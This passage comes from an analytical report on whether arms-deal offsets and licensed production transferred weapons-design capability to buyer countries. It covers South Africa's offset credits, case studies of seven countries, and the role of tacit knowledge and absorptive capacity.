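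Two of the projects were meant to bring in expertise. In the largest, Saab became part-owner of a loss-making aircraft-parts business of the state arms company Denel and agreed to turn it around. For Saab's investment of $6.6 million, the department gave BAE and Saab $1.7 billion of credit, just under a quarter of their whole obligation. (Holden puts the multiplier, the ratio of credit to investment, at 192, but these figures imply about 258.) The business became no more profitable, and the two sides canceled the management agreement after three years, but BAE and Saab kept the credit.

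The other project was Evertrade, a company set up in 2001 to treat medical waste with radio waves, using technology from the American firm Stericycle. Thales gave it $4 million and received $171 million in offset credit. Stericycle sold its shares in 2004. Shortly afterwards, city authorities found that Evertrade had left used needles and amputated limbs in plastic bags outside its premises, and the company closed by the end of the year. Evertrade would still appear in a statistical table as a successful $171 million technology transfer.

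A third project involved no technology. Saab paid $1.4 million to restore a heated swimming pool in Port Elizabeth and ran an advertising campaign in Sweden in 2002 and 2003. The department granted a $627 million credit for tourism, assuming that the campaign had caused the whole increase in Scandinavian visitors up to 2011 and that each visitor stayed 17 days and spent $150 a day. If no multiplier was applied, that comes to about 246,000 extra visitors. The department did not account for the football World Cup, which South Africa hosted in 2010.

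Seven failed projects, including Denel and Evertrade, earned just under $3 billion in credit, about 35 percent of the dollar total. Erwin defended the generous scoring, arguing that a company pushed too hard would recover its costs by charging more over the life of the equipment.

This case is limited as evidence about technology. Holden's figures cover the civilian program, which made up the vast majority of the obligations, but not a separate program in which local firms made parts of the weapons and may have learned more. South Africa's multipliers were also far more generous than those in the American data, where sellers earned about $1.18 of credit per dollar. The case does show that a government can certify that sellers have met their obligations in full when the underlying projects have collapsed. Officials who have promised the public thousands of jobs have a motive to do so.

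### Does making weapons under license lead to making one's own?

Licensed production allows a test of technology transfer that doesn't depend on credits, because a country that learns from foreign designs might be expected to produce more of its own. After the Cold War, arms makers in the traditional supplier countries worried that licensed production would lead to indigenous production, and one researcher tested whether it does. The researcher compared figures for twelve countries over 25 years, did case studies of Japan, Israel, Australia and the ASEAN countries, and sent a questionnaire to arms dealers and suppliers. All three methods showed that the value of a country's indigenous production did not result from the value of its licensed production.

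A panel of experts agreed, saying that countries had used licenses and joint ventures to establish an arms industry, but that strategic, political and economic motives drove both licensed and indigenous production. This is what one would expect if determined governments sign licenses, fund laboratories and design weapons all at once, in which case the licenses may help without being the cause.

The comparison uses the value of production, but engineers could learn more from one license for a guided missile than from ten for trucks. Twelve countries are also too few to detect anything but a strong relationship. The result is good evidence that a country can't develop its own designs simply by making more under license, but weaker evidence that engineers learn nothing from licensed production.

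In a master's thesis, Confer examined a narrower group, "second-tier" producers. These are industrialized countries whose arms industries are smaller than those of the leading powers but can match them in some specialties. Confer reviewed the published literature and tracked the ratio of arms exports to imports in Brazil, Turkey, South Korea and Sweden, in most cases from around 1980 to 2006. Confer concluded that offsets had not substantially raised the technology level of buyers' arms industries, and that countries rarely succeeded in using them to become self-sufficient. Countries that used offsets to become specialized suppliers to the global market did succeed.

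Confer drew on much the same literature as Brauer and Dunne, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. The trade ratios are new evidence, but an export boom may result from a neighbor's war or a weak currency. The finding about specialized suppliers may be more useful. A firm that makes one component for a foreign manufacturer has learned a real skill, even though its country still cannot build the whole weapon. In AI, the equivalent might be a company that is very good at cooling data centers.

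The World Peace Foundation's *Internationalization in the arms trade* is more favorable to direct offsets, which it describes as often transferring know-how and production capacity. It cites an Airbus deal that built up capacity in Indonesia to produce military transport planes. That is a gain in production, level four on the scale of capability, and is compatible with Brauer and Dunne's finding if the planes remain Airbus designs.

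### The worry that offsets created competitors

American officials have often feared the opposite of what Brauer and Dunne found. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in its 2016 report that technology transfers may increase research and investment abroad and so help create competitors. It also noted that American manufacturers sometimes hire a foreign supplier to meet a short-term offset requirement and then keep using that supplier for the long term.

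Much of this concern is about lost orders, which hurt American suppliers but don't necessarily involve technology transfer. A Polish firm that wins a contract from an American parts maker may already have known how to make the part. Schinasi described a case in which a large American manufacturer required one of its subcontractors to license a subsystem to a foreign company, which later developed a similar subsystem and competed against the subcontractor. This is the result buyers want from technology transfer. But Schinasi gave only this one example from almost 15 years of GAO work on offsets, and did not name the companies.

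According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, technology transfers in 2015 were equivalent to 0.11 percent of American research spending. Even a small share can be important, because total research spending includes drugs and software, and a single radar design can matter a great deal to the few companies that make radars.

Flamm noted that in 1994 the United States accounted for more than 70 percent of military research spending by NATO countries and Japan, yet delivered only about half of the world's arms exports. Flamm suggested that the United States had in effect paid for part of its allies' weapons development through licensed production, joint development and cheap sales of advanced components. A European company could buy an American radar for little more than it cost to make, put it in a European fighter and avoid the expense of designing one.

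The two percentages are not comparable, because the research figure leaves out Russia and China and the export figure includes them. Some of the gap would therefore exist even if no American technology had ever left the country. Flamm himself described the inference as speculation. His radar example also involves a purchase, and a company that buys finished radars can compete in the fighter market without learning to design them.

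There is still good reason to think that American technology helped US allies. During the Cold War the US government itself negotiated, designed and funded offsets to strengthen its alliances, according to Transparency International U.S., and it withdrew from them in 1990. Most of these allies were already industrial powers, and Washington wanted them to be able to make weapons. The Gulf chip deals don't fit that aim well, because their published conditions are meant to keep American control over who uses the technology.

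### What a fair test would need

The ideal test would follow pairs of similar countries that bought the same weapon, one with offsets and one without. Few such pairs exist. By 2007 more than 130 countries, virtually every participant in the international arms market, demanded offsets, according to a source that Confer cites. Researchers must instead compare countries that asked for different kinds of offset, and countries do not choose these at random. Schinasi reported that a buyer's demands depend on its aims and, to some extent, on its level of economic development. A country with aircraft factories can ask for work on the aircraft, while one without them may have to settle for a hotel or a fish farm. If the first country later has the better aircraft industry, the offset may have contributed little.

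Technology also crosses borders when companies form joint ventures to enter foreign markets, when foreign firms buy small American ones, and when engineers study abroad and come home. An offset office can claim credit for all of a country's improvement, much as Saab did with the Scandinavian tourists, or, if the country doesn't improve, argue that things would have been worse without the offset.

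Secrecy makes both claims hard to check. Most buying governments do not publish the details of offset projects. The American data are public only as totals, although a company can authorize the release of its own figures, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025). Congress created a national commission on offsets in 1999, but the commission stopped work after the change of administration in 2001 without issuing a final report. It is hard to know which way the secrecy biases the literature, because governments have reason to hide both embarrassing failures like Evertrade and successful transfers of missile guidance.

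Most of the negative findings are about economics, but an offset can be a bad investment and still spread a capability. Suppose a country pays an extra $200 million to learn how to overhaul its own jet engines, when a foreign contractor would have done the work for $100 million less over the life of the fleet. An economist would call the deal a loss, but a general who expects an embargo might think it worth the money, and an exporting government that wants to keep the skill at home should count it as a transfer. Offsets also sometimes make money without spreading any military skill, as when one pays for a profitable hotel. Brauer and Dunne's finding on technology is therefore more relevant here than their findings on cost and jobs, but it has less evidence behind it because cost and jobs are easier to measure.

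I put the most weight on the pattern that appears in different kinds of evidence. Offsets rarely improved a whole arms industry, but some firms learned to make particular things. It is still unclear how often firms did so and how much the offsets contributed.

The average may also hide important exceptions. If nineteen countries learned almost nothing from offsets but a twentieth used them to help build its own missiles, a review could correctly report that technology transfer was rare, and the twentieth country's neighbors would still have good reason to be alarmed. Brauer and Dunne's "very few exceptions" therefore matter, as does whether those countries succeeded because of offsets.

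## Which buyers went on to design their own weapons, and did offsets get them there?

*Global Arms Trade* (1991), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, reported that arms sales were increasingly spreading the means to produce modern weapons, and even to develop them. It grouped South Korea, Brazil, India, Taiwan, Australia, Indonesia and Singapore as "developing defense industrial nations". In 2021–25 South Korea was the world's ninth-largest arms exporter, with ten times the market share of Brazil or Australia, according to George, Djokic and colleagues' *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (2026). The other four were not among the 25 largest.

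All seven countries bought foreign weapons and wanted work or technology in return, so that alone can't explain why only some went on to design their own. Four things help explain the difference: what the buyer demanded, what the seller delivered, what the country could do ten to twenty years later, and what else it spent on research, people and orders.

### A common yardstick

The nearest thing to a common measure also comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), where George and colleagues work. *Arms-Production Capabilities in the Indo-Pacific Region* (Béraud-Sudreau, Liang and colleagues, 2022) scored eleven governments on their ability to supply their own forces. The score adds up the share of major arms acquired in 2016–20 that the country designed itself, the share it made under license (at half weight), the sales of its arms companies (counted in two ways),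 and its work on uncrewed boats and submarines (at quarter weight). Before weighting, each part runs from 0 to 100, the best result in the group. China came first with 330 points out of a possible 375.

The table shows four of the countries. The percentages measure military value, not price, and a weapon counts as a country's own design even if it has a foreign engine.

| Country | Score (rank) | Own designs, all arms | Made under license | Own designs, aircraft | Own designs, ships |
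|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 131 (2nd) | 74% | 16% | 64% | 100% |
| South Korea | 92 (3rd) | 44% | 20% | 28% | 54% |
| India | 90 (4th) | 16% | 58% | 6% | 79% |
| Malaysia | 21 (10th) | 0% | 28% | Not published | Not published |

South Korea and India have almost equal scores, but licensed production supplies about 41 of India's 90 points. Without it, South Korea would have about 77 points, India about 49, and Malaysia none. It is reasonable to count licensed production toward self-reliance, since a country that makes its own spare parts can keep fighting during an embargo. But a score that includes licensed production can't also be evidence that licensed production leads countries to design their own weapons, so the share of own designs is the better test here.

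### South Korea

South Korea set out in the 1970s to depend less on American weapons. It founded a state weapons laboratory, the Agency for Defense Development, in 1970, and levied a special defense tax from 1975 to 1990. Korean companies made American rifles and helicopters under license, and in the 1980s Korean Air assembled F-5 fighters. South Korea had therefore reached the lower end of level four, producing to someone else's design, before its best-known offset deal.

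In 1991, South Korea chose the F-16 fighter from General Dynamics, whose aircraft business later became part of Lockheed Martin. The American factory built 12 of the 120 aircraft, and Samsung assembled 36 from kits and manufactured 72 under license. South Korea also demanded offsets worth about 30 percent of the price, including help with designing a trainer jet. The US government usually stays out of offset agreements, but a president can make exceptions, and *Defense Industry Offsets* (Hobbs, 2025) lists one for South Korea in 1989.

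The trainer became the T-50, which first flew in 2002. The Korean government paid about 70 percent of the development cost, Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI) 17 percent and Lockheed Martin 13 percent. Lockheed Martin also took responsibility for some of the hardest parts, including the wings, flight controls and avionics, while Korean engineers learned to run an entire aircraft program. The offset let them learn from Lockheed Martin, but it would have produced only a paper design if the government hadn't funded the aircraft and then ordered it for its own air force.

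South Korea tried the same approach again when it bought American F-35 fighters in 2014, hoping to get technology to build its own fighter. In 2015 the US government refused to license four of the most important items, including the radar and an infrared sensor. The Agency for Defense Development and the Korean company Hanwha then developed a radar with some foreign help, and the new fighter, the KF-21, which uses American engines, first flew in 2022. Béraud-Sudreau and colleagues write that the refusal accelerated South Korea's self-reliance policy.

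Aircraft, the subject of the famous deals, are also South Korea's weakest field in the table. In 2016–20 it designed 28 percent of the aircraft it acquired but all of its armored vehicles. Its tanks come from industrial conglomerates that learned mass production by making civilian goods. Foreign help mattered there too. An American company designed South Korea's first modern tank, the K1, in the 1980s, and Korean engineers designed the next one. Korean yards built German submarines under license and now build a much larger one of their own, which Béraud-Sudreau and colleagues partly credit to the transfers that came with the licenses.

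Newer figures show South Korea's lead over other buyers widening. Its arms imports fell by 54 percent between 2016–20 and 2021–25, while its exports rose by 24 percent. At the end of 2025 foreign customers had ordered or chosen 820 of its tanks and fire-support vehicles, more than 1,100 artillery pieces and 88 combat aircraft. Its four companies among the world's 100 largest arms makers had arms revenues of $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Xinhua's *World's top arms makers post record revenues of 766 bln USD* (2026). The five largest Korean companies had arms sales of about $7.3 billion in 2020. Mergers make the two lists hard to compare, and revenues rose across the industry in 2025, at 85 of the 100 companies, according to SIPRI's *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026).

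South Korea now negotiates offsets as a seller. When Indonesia ordered three South Korean submarines, Indonesian workers helped build only the third. Indonesia gained more from a South Korean design for landing ships, which it largely builds itself and has the right to export.

South Korea also spends about 5 percent of its economic output on civilian and military research combined, among the highest shares in the world. It is the best case for the view that offsets help, since a specific offset demand led to a specific aircraft, but it equally supports the view that the buyer has to pay for most of the learning.

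### Japan

Japanese engineers had designed some of the best fighters of the Second World War before the country had any offsets. The American occupation then banned aircraft production for seven years. From the mid-1950s Mitsubishi made a series of American fighters under license, each more advanced than the last, and in the 1970s it produced the F-1, a supersonic attack aircraft of Japanese design.

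When Japan planned a successor in the 1980s, its industry wanted to design that too. American officials, worried about the trade deficit and a future competitor, pressed Japan to buy or adapt an American aircraft instead. In 1988 the two governments agreed to develop an enlarged F-16, which became the F-2. Members of Congress objected that the United States was giving away too much, and in 1989 the new Bush administration obtained clearer terms, under which American companies would get about 40 percent of the work although Japan was paying for the development.

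The United States withheld the source code for the F-16's flight-control computer. (Source code is the version of a program that engineers can read and change.) A modern fighter is unstable without constant corrections from that computer, so Japanese engineers had to write their own program for the F-2, which had a different wing. Japan also had to give the United States any improvements it made to the American technology free of charge, and let American companies buy some Japanese technology. The Americans were most interested in a method of making a wing from composite materials in one piece and a radar that steers its beam electronically. Lockheed Martin gained practice with the wing method by making some of the F-2's wing structures.

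The F-2 flew in 1995 and entered service in 2000. Japan cut its order from 130 aircraft to 94, and each cost roughly $100 million, several times the price of an F-16. Japanese engineers learned to write flight-control software and to combine a Japanese radar and wing with an American airframe. But Japan was already at level five, so the F-2 did not move it up the scale. Japan may even have lost some design experience, because engineers who adapt an existing airframe make fewer of the basic design choices.

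Japan bought F-35s instead of designing its next fighter alone, and since 2022 it has been developing a new fighter with Britain and Italy. It was the world's sixth-largest arms importer in 2021–25, and 95 percent of those imports came from the United States. A country that can design most kinds of weapon may still find it cheaper, or politically wiser, to buy them.

The licenses of the 1950s and 1960s probably did more to help Japan design its own weapons than the F-2 did. They gave experienced designers and a recovering industry modern jets to study when Japan was furthest behind. Much of the remaining help came from Japan's civilian industry. Arms made up only 13 percent of the 2020 sales of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, the country's largest arms producer.

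### Turkey

The Turkish case is the hardest to interpret, because the country's best-known weapons did not come from the company that received the offsets. Turkey chose the F-16 in 1983 and insisted on producing it at home. From 1987, TAI, a joint venture in which General Dynamics held a large minority stake, assembled all but 8 of the first 160 aircraft, and it later built 46 for Egypt. Turkey had mostly maintained American aircraft before the program, which took it from level two to level four.

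Building fighters to American drawings at TAI did not make Turkey a designer of fighters in the following decade. The next steps were upgrades to transport and early-warning aircraft, which put Turkey at level three for those types. Government policy changed more slowly. A fund created in 1985 used levies on goods such as fuel, alcohol and tobacco to pay for defense projects. In 2004 ministers canceled several large purchases, including tanks and attack helicopters, in favor of programs that gave Turkish companies more of the design work. Turkish companies bought out TAI's foreign owners the following year.

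Turkey next developed drones. The United States declined to sell it armed ones. TAI developed the Anka, but the most successful model, the Bayraktar TB2, came from Baykar, a private family firm that began by making car parts. One of its owners had studied at the University of Pennsylvania and MIT. The TB2 first flew in 2014 with an Austrian engine and used a Canadian camera system. When Canada stopped supplying the cameras in 2020, the Turkish company Aselsan replaced them. Turkey had founded Aselsan in 1975, during an American arms embargo over Cyprus and almost ten years before the F-16 deal.

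Turkey changed suppliers to get better terms when it bought the Russian S-400 air-defense system, but it lost far more production work than it gained. *Defense offsets and political leverage* (Spindel 2024) notes that Turkey wanted the technology as much as the missiles and considered suppliers outside NATO more willing to share it. Russia delivered complete systems in 2019. In response, the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 program, for which Turkish companies were making hundreds of different parts, and later imposed sanctions on Turkey's arms-procurement agency.

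Turkey was the eleventh-largest arms exporter in 2021–25, and its exports had more than doubled since the previous five years. Five Turkish companies were among the top 100 arms companies in 2025, with combined arms revenues of $14.5 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Five Turkish defense firms make SIPRI's global Top 100*. In 2024, TAI flew a prototype of the Kaan fighter, which used American engines. The F-16 work may well have helped with the Kaan, since it gave TAI decades of practice with fighter structures. It is much harder to see how that work contributed to the TB2, beyond enlarging Turkey's pool of suppliers and engineers.

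### India

India was designing a jet fighter before it began making foreign ones in large numbers. The Marut, designed under the German engineer Kurt Tank, flew in 1961. The following year India agreed to make the Soviet MiG-21, and it later produced several other foreign aircraft, ending with the Su-30MKI. This long practice at making foreign designs did not lead to a strong design industry at home. Of the aircraft India acquired in 2016–20, it designed 6 percent and made 75 percent under license.

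India stopped designing fighters for about two decades after the Marut. It began work on the Tejas in 1983, by which time many of the Marut's designers had left, and the aircraft did not fly until 2001. The Tejas uses an American engine and, according to Béraud-Sudreau and colleagues, was still not fully operational in 2022. India's domestic tank, the Arjun, was also long delayed, and the army acquired 124 of them while continuing to buy Russian T-90s.

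Desouza blames India's difficulties on small research budgets, very little basic research, a weak industrial base and a shortage of creative recruits. India spent more on its military than South Korea did in 2021, $77 billion against $50 billion, but it spends about 0.65 percent of its economic output on research, roughly an eighth of South Korea's share.

Indian warships show that licensed production can lead to design even in a country with these weaknesses. From 1966 a Bombay shipyard built British Leander-class frigates under license. The Indian Navy had set up its own design office two years earlier, and its staff modified the later ships, then enlarged the design into the new Godavari class, which entered service in 1983. By 2016–20 Indian designs made up 79 percent of the ships India acquired, although many engines and weapons were foreign. After each licensed ship, naval designers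 had a new Indian one to work on, while the aircraft industry usually moved on to another foreign model.

India introduced a formal offset policy in 2005, long after its first licenses, and Spindel describes how the government kept revising it. At first, any seller with a contract above about $45 million had to place 30 percent of its value in India, which produced more projects than officials could supervise. In 2011 the government added multipliers for technology transfer, and in 2016 it raised the threshold to about $305 million. The 2020 rules excluded civil infrastructure and offered multipliers of three or four for critical technology.

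Much of what sellers owed India did not arrive. India's state auditor reported in 2020 that sellers claimed to have met only 59 percent of the offsets due by the end of 2018, and that the defense ministry had accepted less than half of those claims. The auditors found no case in which a foreign seller had transferred high technology to Indian industry. Talks about moving an entire F-16 production line to India stalled over technology transfer and doubts about Indian manufacturing. By March 2023, Spindel writes, the plan had been reduced to a memorandum between Lockheed Martin and the Indian company Tata to make 29 sets of wings.

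India has been most independent in weapons that nobody would sell it. Béraud-Sudreau and colleagues single out its land-attack missiles, including those that can carry nuclear warheads, and its nuclear-powered missile submarines. India had foreign help with some of these, notably from Russia on the submarines, but no license to copy a finished product. India was still the world's second-largest arms importer in 2021–25.

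### Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia

Brazil started by training engineers. In 1950 it founded an aeronautical institute with help from MIT professors, and the institute's graduates later staffed Embraer, the state aircraft maker created in 1969. Embraer was already selling a Brazilian-designed passenger plane and making an Italian jet trainer under license when Brazil joined Italy in 1981 to develop the AMX, a light attack aircraft. Embraer did about 30 percent of the work. Because Brazil was helping to pay for development, its engineers took part in the design instead of receiving finished drawings.

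The Brazilian air force ordered only 56 aircraft, but Embraer used its experience with jets on a successful family of small airliners that began flying in 1995. It has since designed a military transport, the KC-390. Portugal and Hungary, which both bought it, received 71 percent of Brazil's arms exports in 2021–25. Embraer has never designed a supersonic fighter, though, and in 2014 Brazil ordered 36 Gripens from the Swedish company Saab, with 15 to be assembled in Brazil. Saab trained several hundred Brazilian engineers in Sweden. It is too early to judge whether any of them will design a Brazilian fighter, since the government has not funded one.

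Saudi Arabia had much less to build on. In 1985 Boeing won the contract for Peace Shield, a network of radars and command centers for Saudi air defense, and agreed to put 35 percent of the value of its technical content into joint ventures in the kingdom. These included Alsalam Aircraft, which overhauled and later upgraded military aircraft, and the Advanced Electronics Company, which made and repaired electronic equipment. The US Air Force ended Boeing's role in Peace Shield in 1991 after delays, but both companies continued to operate.

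Forty years later, Saudi Arabia was the world's third-largest arms importer and got 77 percent of its arms imports from the United States. The companies moved it from level one to level two, with some work at level three, which is a useful gain for a country that had relied on foreign contractors to keep its aircraft flying. Saudi Arabia bought far more than it tried to develop, and it spends about half a percent of economic output on research. Saudi officials now want half of military spending to go to local suppliers by 2030, and put the share at about a quarter in 2024. That share measures where the money goes, so it can rise without any Saudi engineer designing a weapon. The sovereign wealth fund that owns Humain also owns the state arms company that bought Advanced Electronics, so it has direct experience of what such ventures can achieve.

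Malaysia spread its demands most widely, asking for work in green technology, health care and education as well as aerospace. When it bought naval guns from the British company BAE, BAE sponsored a postgraduate course in cybersecurity at Malaysia's defense university. Malaysia's offset policy, formally adopted in 2011 and run by the finance ministry, requires offsets of 100 percent on contracts above about $16 million. But between 2010 and 2020, $10.3 billion of contracts produced only $6.7 billion of obligations, or 65 percent.

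Malaysian officials modeled their offset program on those of South Korea, Japan and Turkey, but Malaysia acquired no major weapons of its own design in 2016–20. It has since ordered 148 locally developed armored vehicles on imported chassis, and in 2023 it ordered 18 light fighters derived from South Korea's T-50. According to research that Spindel cites, nearly 40 percent of the Malaysian firms that received offsets still relied on foreign technology, parts and machinery, and most projects involved simple metalwork or making parts to a customer's drawings.

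### Do offsets help only countries that can already manufacture?

Spindel's general explanation for this pattern is that direct offsets make the two sides depend on each other, because the seller comes to rely on parts from the buyer's factories. Britain used such requirements to bring in production lines and could drop its formal policy in 2012 because moving the work elsewhere would have been expensive for the companies. Suppliers of parts gain power too. When Germany stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia in 2018, it also held up British sales of the Eurofighter, which contains German components.

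In an indirect offset, the buyer gets a weapon and, say, a university course, and depends on the seller for both. Spindel argues that only countries with advanced manufacturing can make good use of direct offsets, because sellers won't trust other countries to make important components. Those countries settle for indirect offsets, which leave them on the margins of the arms trade. Governments often hope that indirect offsets will develop their industry enough to make direct ones possible, but Spindel considers this mostly wishful thinking.

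In most of the national cases, buyers with stronger industry got further in designing their own weapons. Japan had an experienced industry, and by 1991 South Korea was a major manufacturer of ships, cars and electronics. Malaysia and Saudi Arabia had little comparable industry, and India's aircraft makers had a poor reputation. Four of the seven helicopters India sold to Ecuador crashed, and in 2015 Ecuador grounded the rest and canceled its order for more.

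Turkey and South Korea fit less well. Turkey had hardly any modern aircraft industry in 1983, yet it was soon assembling F-16s well enough to export them. South Korea was poor when it began making American rifles in the 1970s. Spindel suggests that countries could once build up their industry through direct offsets, but that this has become harder as established producers have become more closely tied to one another. That would account for both exceptions, but it is difficult to test without knowing when the change happened.

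The study also examines only India and Malaysia in detail, both disappointing cases, and draws heavily on visits to a London arms fair in 2015. Spindel sets no threshold for "advanced manufacturing," so one could explain almost any success by saying the country must have been advanced enough. Spindel also aims to explain political leverage, which is different from skill. Saudi mechanics who learn to overhaul a fighter have gained a skill, even if nobody abroad depends on them.

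### A first step, or the country's own effort?

Offsets may have been a necessary first step, since Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Brazil all made foreign aircraft under license before they designed successful jets of their own. The T-50 is the clearest case, because the F-16 offset funded help with that aircraft. India followed the same sequence with frigates, and South Korea with submarines.

Showing that licensed production is necessary, though, would require countries that skipped it and failed, and hardly any country has skipped it. Taiwan did not skip it, although it scored 70 out of 100 for its own designs and nothing for licensed production in SIPRI's index, a result that Béraud-Sudreau and colleagues attribute partly to its limited access to foreign weapons. It had assembled American F-5s in the 1970s and 1980s, and American companies helped it design its own fighter. The TB2 drone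 is a better counterexample than Taiwan, since Baykar had no license for a foreign drone. But a drone is much easier to design than a fighter, and even Baykar used imported parts.

The other reading is that the successful countries would have advanced through their own spending, even without offsets. The comparison between South Korea and India strongly supports this, since India had more licensed production over a longer period but designed much less. Australia is another example. In 2016–20 it made 68 percent of its major arms by value under license, usually with only part of the work done locally, and less than 2 percent were Australian designs. Australia is rich and has good engineers, but it relies on an American security guarantee and has had less reason to pay for independence.

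A country's own spending can't be the whole explanation either. American engineers designed the T-50's wings, and South Korea probably would not have had an equally good aircraft by 2002 without their help. Desouza reaches a similar conclusion about Israel and South Korea, which received American technology for decades and made a large national effort to use it. Some countries that spent heavily on research might have learned to design their own weapons without foreign help, but more slowly and at greater cost.

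The cases best fit the claim that foreign licenses and offsets saved time for countries that already employed designers and had money and orders ready for a next product. Without those, the deals produced factories that could only repeat what the license had taught them. India's frigates and fighters are stronger evidence for this than a comparison between countries, because the two programs shared a national budget, schools and politics but had different plans for the next design.

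Several of the successes also followed refusals to supply technology or arms. South Korea developed its fighter radar after Washington withheld one, Japan wrote its own flight-control program, and an embargo led Turkey to found Aselsan. These cases don't show that withholding technology is futile, because a refusal that ended a program is less likely to become famous than one that led to a new radar, and all three countries had capable engineers and governments willing to pay. But exporters can't assume that a refusal will stop a country with those advantages from developing the technology itself.

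The table grades each country's capability in military aircraft, the one field in which all seven countries sought work or skills. The five levels are using (1), maintaining (2), adapting (3), producing (4) and designing (5). Each grade is a judgment based on the most advanced work the country had shown it could do.

| Country | Main deals | Before | After | What offsets and licenses probably contributed |
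|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | F-16 production, from 1991 | 4, mostly kit assembly | 5, with American engines | Sped up the T-50; the government paid most of the cost |
| Japan | Licensed fighters from the mid-1950s; F-2 from 1988 | 2 in the mid-1950s, but with wartime designers | 5 | Helped it catch up after the war; little change of level from the F-2 |
| Turkey | F-16 production, agreed in 1983 | 2 | 5 for drones; fighter still in development | Built up TAI; little visible link to Baykar's drones |
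| India | MiG-21 and later licenses, from 1962; offset policy from 2005 | 5, with a German chief designer and British engines | Mostly 4; 5 for the Tejas, with an American engine | Large production capacity, little design skill |
| Brazil | AMX from 1981; Gripen from 2014 | 5 for small transports, 4 for jets | 5 for transports, 4 for fighters | Jet experience from joint design; too early to judge the Gripen |
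| Saudi Arabia | Peace Shield, from 1985 | 1 | 2, with some work at 3 | Most of the gain in maintenance |
| Malaysia | Offset policy, from 2011 | 2 | 2, plus simple parts at 4 | Training and parts work, no aircraft design |

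## Why does know-how so often stay with the seller?

Indian engineers learned little about designing aircraft even though their factories had the drawings, tools and instructions for the MiG-21 and several later planes. Sellers withhold some of what they know, but a lot of know-how stays with them even when they aren't trying to keep it, because nobody wrote it down or because the buyer's engineers can't yet use it.

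### Skill that nobody has written down

The most detailed study of the problem, MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), draws on interviews with American weapons designers and on the history of each country's program. It distinguishes explicit knowledge, which can be written down and passed on, from tacit knowledge, which people have but haven't put into words and perhaps can't, such as how to ride a bicycle.

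The physicists who built the first atomic bomb expected the design work to be simple. The first plan for their Los Alamos laboratory, from the fall of 1942, had room for 43 people. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them solving practical problems such as how to cast explosives without cracks, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

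In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a diagram and detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet designers set out to copy it. They had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, recalled having to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb*, Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of the research, reports that Britain's copy also took longer than the original, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

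Part of the Soviet delay had little to do with unwritten skill, because the country had to build a plutonium industry in the ruins of a war. Every country's first test also seems to have worked, even though most of these countries had no close contact with an earlier program. A determined government can evidently recreate the missing skill, although it has to repeat much of the learning.

American nuclear weapons designers said that a newcomer with the right physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried to write a classified textbook and given up. The designers had a motive to stress experience because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests, but an example from the factory floor is harder to dismiss. Workers making one warhead had to clean the oxide off a metal surface before bonding it to another. Engineers tried several instruments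 to judge when the surface was ready, and none worked as well as a worker watching it turn from shiny to slightly hazy. A factory abroad could have the complete drawings for that part and still make bad bonds.

Know-how usually spreads when a country sends its own people abroad to work and brings them home. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) found that successful nuclear programs almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. Five of South Africa's laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, mostly in peaceful nuclear technology.

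Carrigan also describes what happens without a teacher. Many of Iran's first uranium centrifuges flew apart, and the engineers traced the fault to technicians who had assembled the parts with bare hands. Traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a rotor turning 60,000 times a minute. An experienced colleague could have told them to wear gloves. Iran lost only some machines and probably weeks of work, but building a jet engine involves a great many such details.

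### What the buyer already knows

A seller who is willing to teach can teach only so much to a buyer who lacks the background. Cohen and Levinthal gave this idea its standard name in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), defining the term as a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. A company's own research therefore produces inventions and also helps its staff understand other people's.

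A buyer's ability to recognize valuable know-how matters before anyone signs a contract. In the invented fighter deal, the air force wanted an engine-repair package. Negotiators who had overhauled a simpler engine would know which procedures were hard and insist on practicing them, while those without that experience might accept a year of lectures.

Strength in one field doesn't make up for weakness in another. The Soviet bomb team had first-rate physicists who knew little about mass production, and in 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer to run that side of the work.

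Analysts can use absorptive capacity to predict whether a country will learn from a deal only if they measure it beforehand, for example by counting the engineers already working in the field or the local money spent on research in it. If they decide afterwards that any country that failed to learn must have lacked absorptive capacity, the explanation is circular.

The amount a newcomer needs to know has probably grown. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) compares Germany, which built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, with China, which struggled a century later to match American stealth fighters despite espionage and far easier access to information. The paper attributes the difference to an exponential rise in the complexity of weapons, which has made imitation so hard that it no longer saves time or money.

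Small faults matter more in complex machines. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) points out that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. If a machine has 1,000 parts that must all work, and each is 99.9 percent reliable, the whole machine works only about 37 percent of the time. Backup systems make real aircraft much safer than that, but they also add parts that someone has to get to work together.

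Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh each replied to the argument in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh et al., 2019). Caution is warranted because two cases can't establish a trend over a century, and stealth fighters are among the hardest weapons to copy. A weapon can also be useful without equaling the American one. China has since replaced the Russian engines originally used in its J-20 stealth fighter with Chinese ones, so its reliance on Russian engines was temporary.

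Gilli and Gilli were writing mainly about countries that copy without permission. A buyer with a cooperative seller should do better, because it can ask questions. Still, their argument helps explain why local workers might learn more from building a 1950s fighter under license than from building a modern one, where each worker sees a smaller fraction of the whole.

### What sellers hold back

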